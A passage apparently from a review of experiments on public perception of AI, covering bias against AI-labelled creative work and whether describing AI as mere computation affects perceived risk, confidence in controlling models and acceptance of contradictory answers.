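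Existing evidence gives some support to the idea that people are protecting human distinctiveness. *Human bias in evaluating AI product creativity* reports that an AI label lowered creativity ratings only for highly useful products, and most strongly among people who felt threatened by AI. In one of the four experiments in PsyPost's *Artworks are perceived as less creative and aesthetically valuable*, only people who believed that creativity is uniquely human showed the bias. But the studies did not assign these feelings and beliefs at random. Someone who believes that only humans can be creative will rate a machine's picture as less creative to be consistent, whether or not they feel threatened.

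### Concern about risk

None of these experiments tested whether calling an AI mere computation makes people worry less about its dangers. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) has suitable measures, including how threatened people felt and whether they supported banning advanced AI. Its participants read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that does calculations and searches for information. In one version, Corion gives up its calculations to read about wind and heat. The versions differ in what Corion does on its own rather than in how someone describes the same machine.

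Two of the experiments on explanations provide hints. Xu and colleagues found that people who read the explanation were slightly less likely to suspect Neo of bad intentions. The explanation also included a promise that Neo did not record sensitive information, which alone might have reassured them. Chen and colleagues found that people who had watched the machine video were more confident that they could get language models to do what they wanted than people who had seen no video (5.15 against 4.70 out of 7). People who had watched the tool video were even more confident (5.39). This is a belief about control, but it concerns everyday use, not whether AI could become dangerous.

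The machine video also made people more careful about accepting self-contradictory answers. In the second experiment, participants answered factual questions with help from an invented language model that gave some self-contradictory answers. People who had seen the machine video accepted 57 per cent of these, compared with 62 per cent among all participants.
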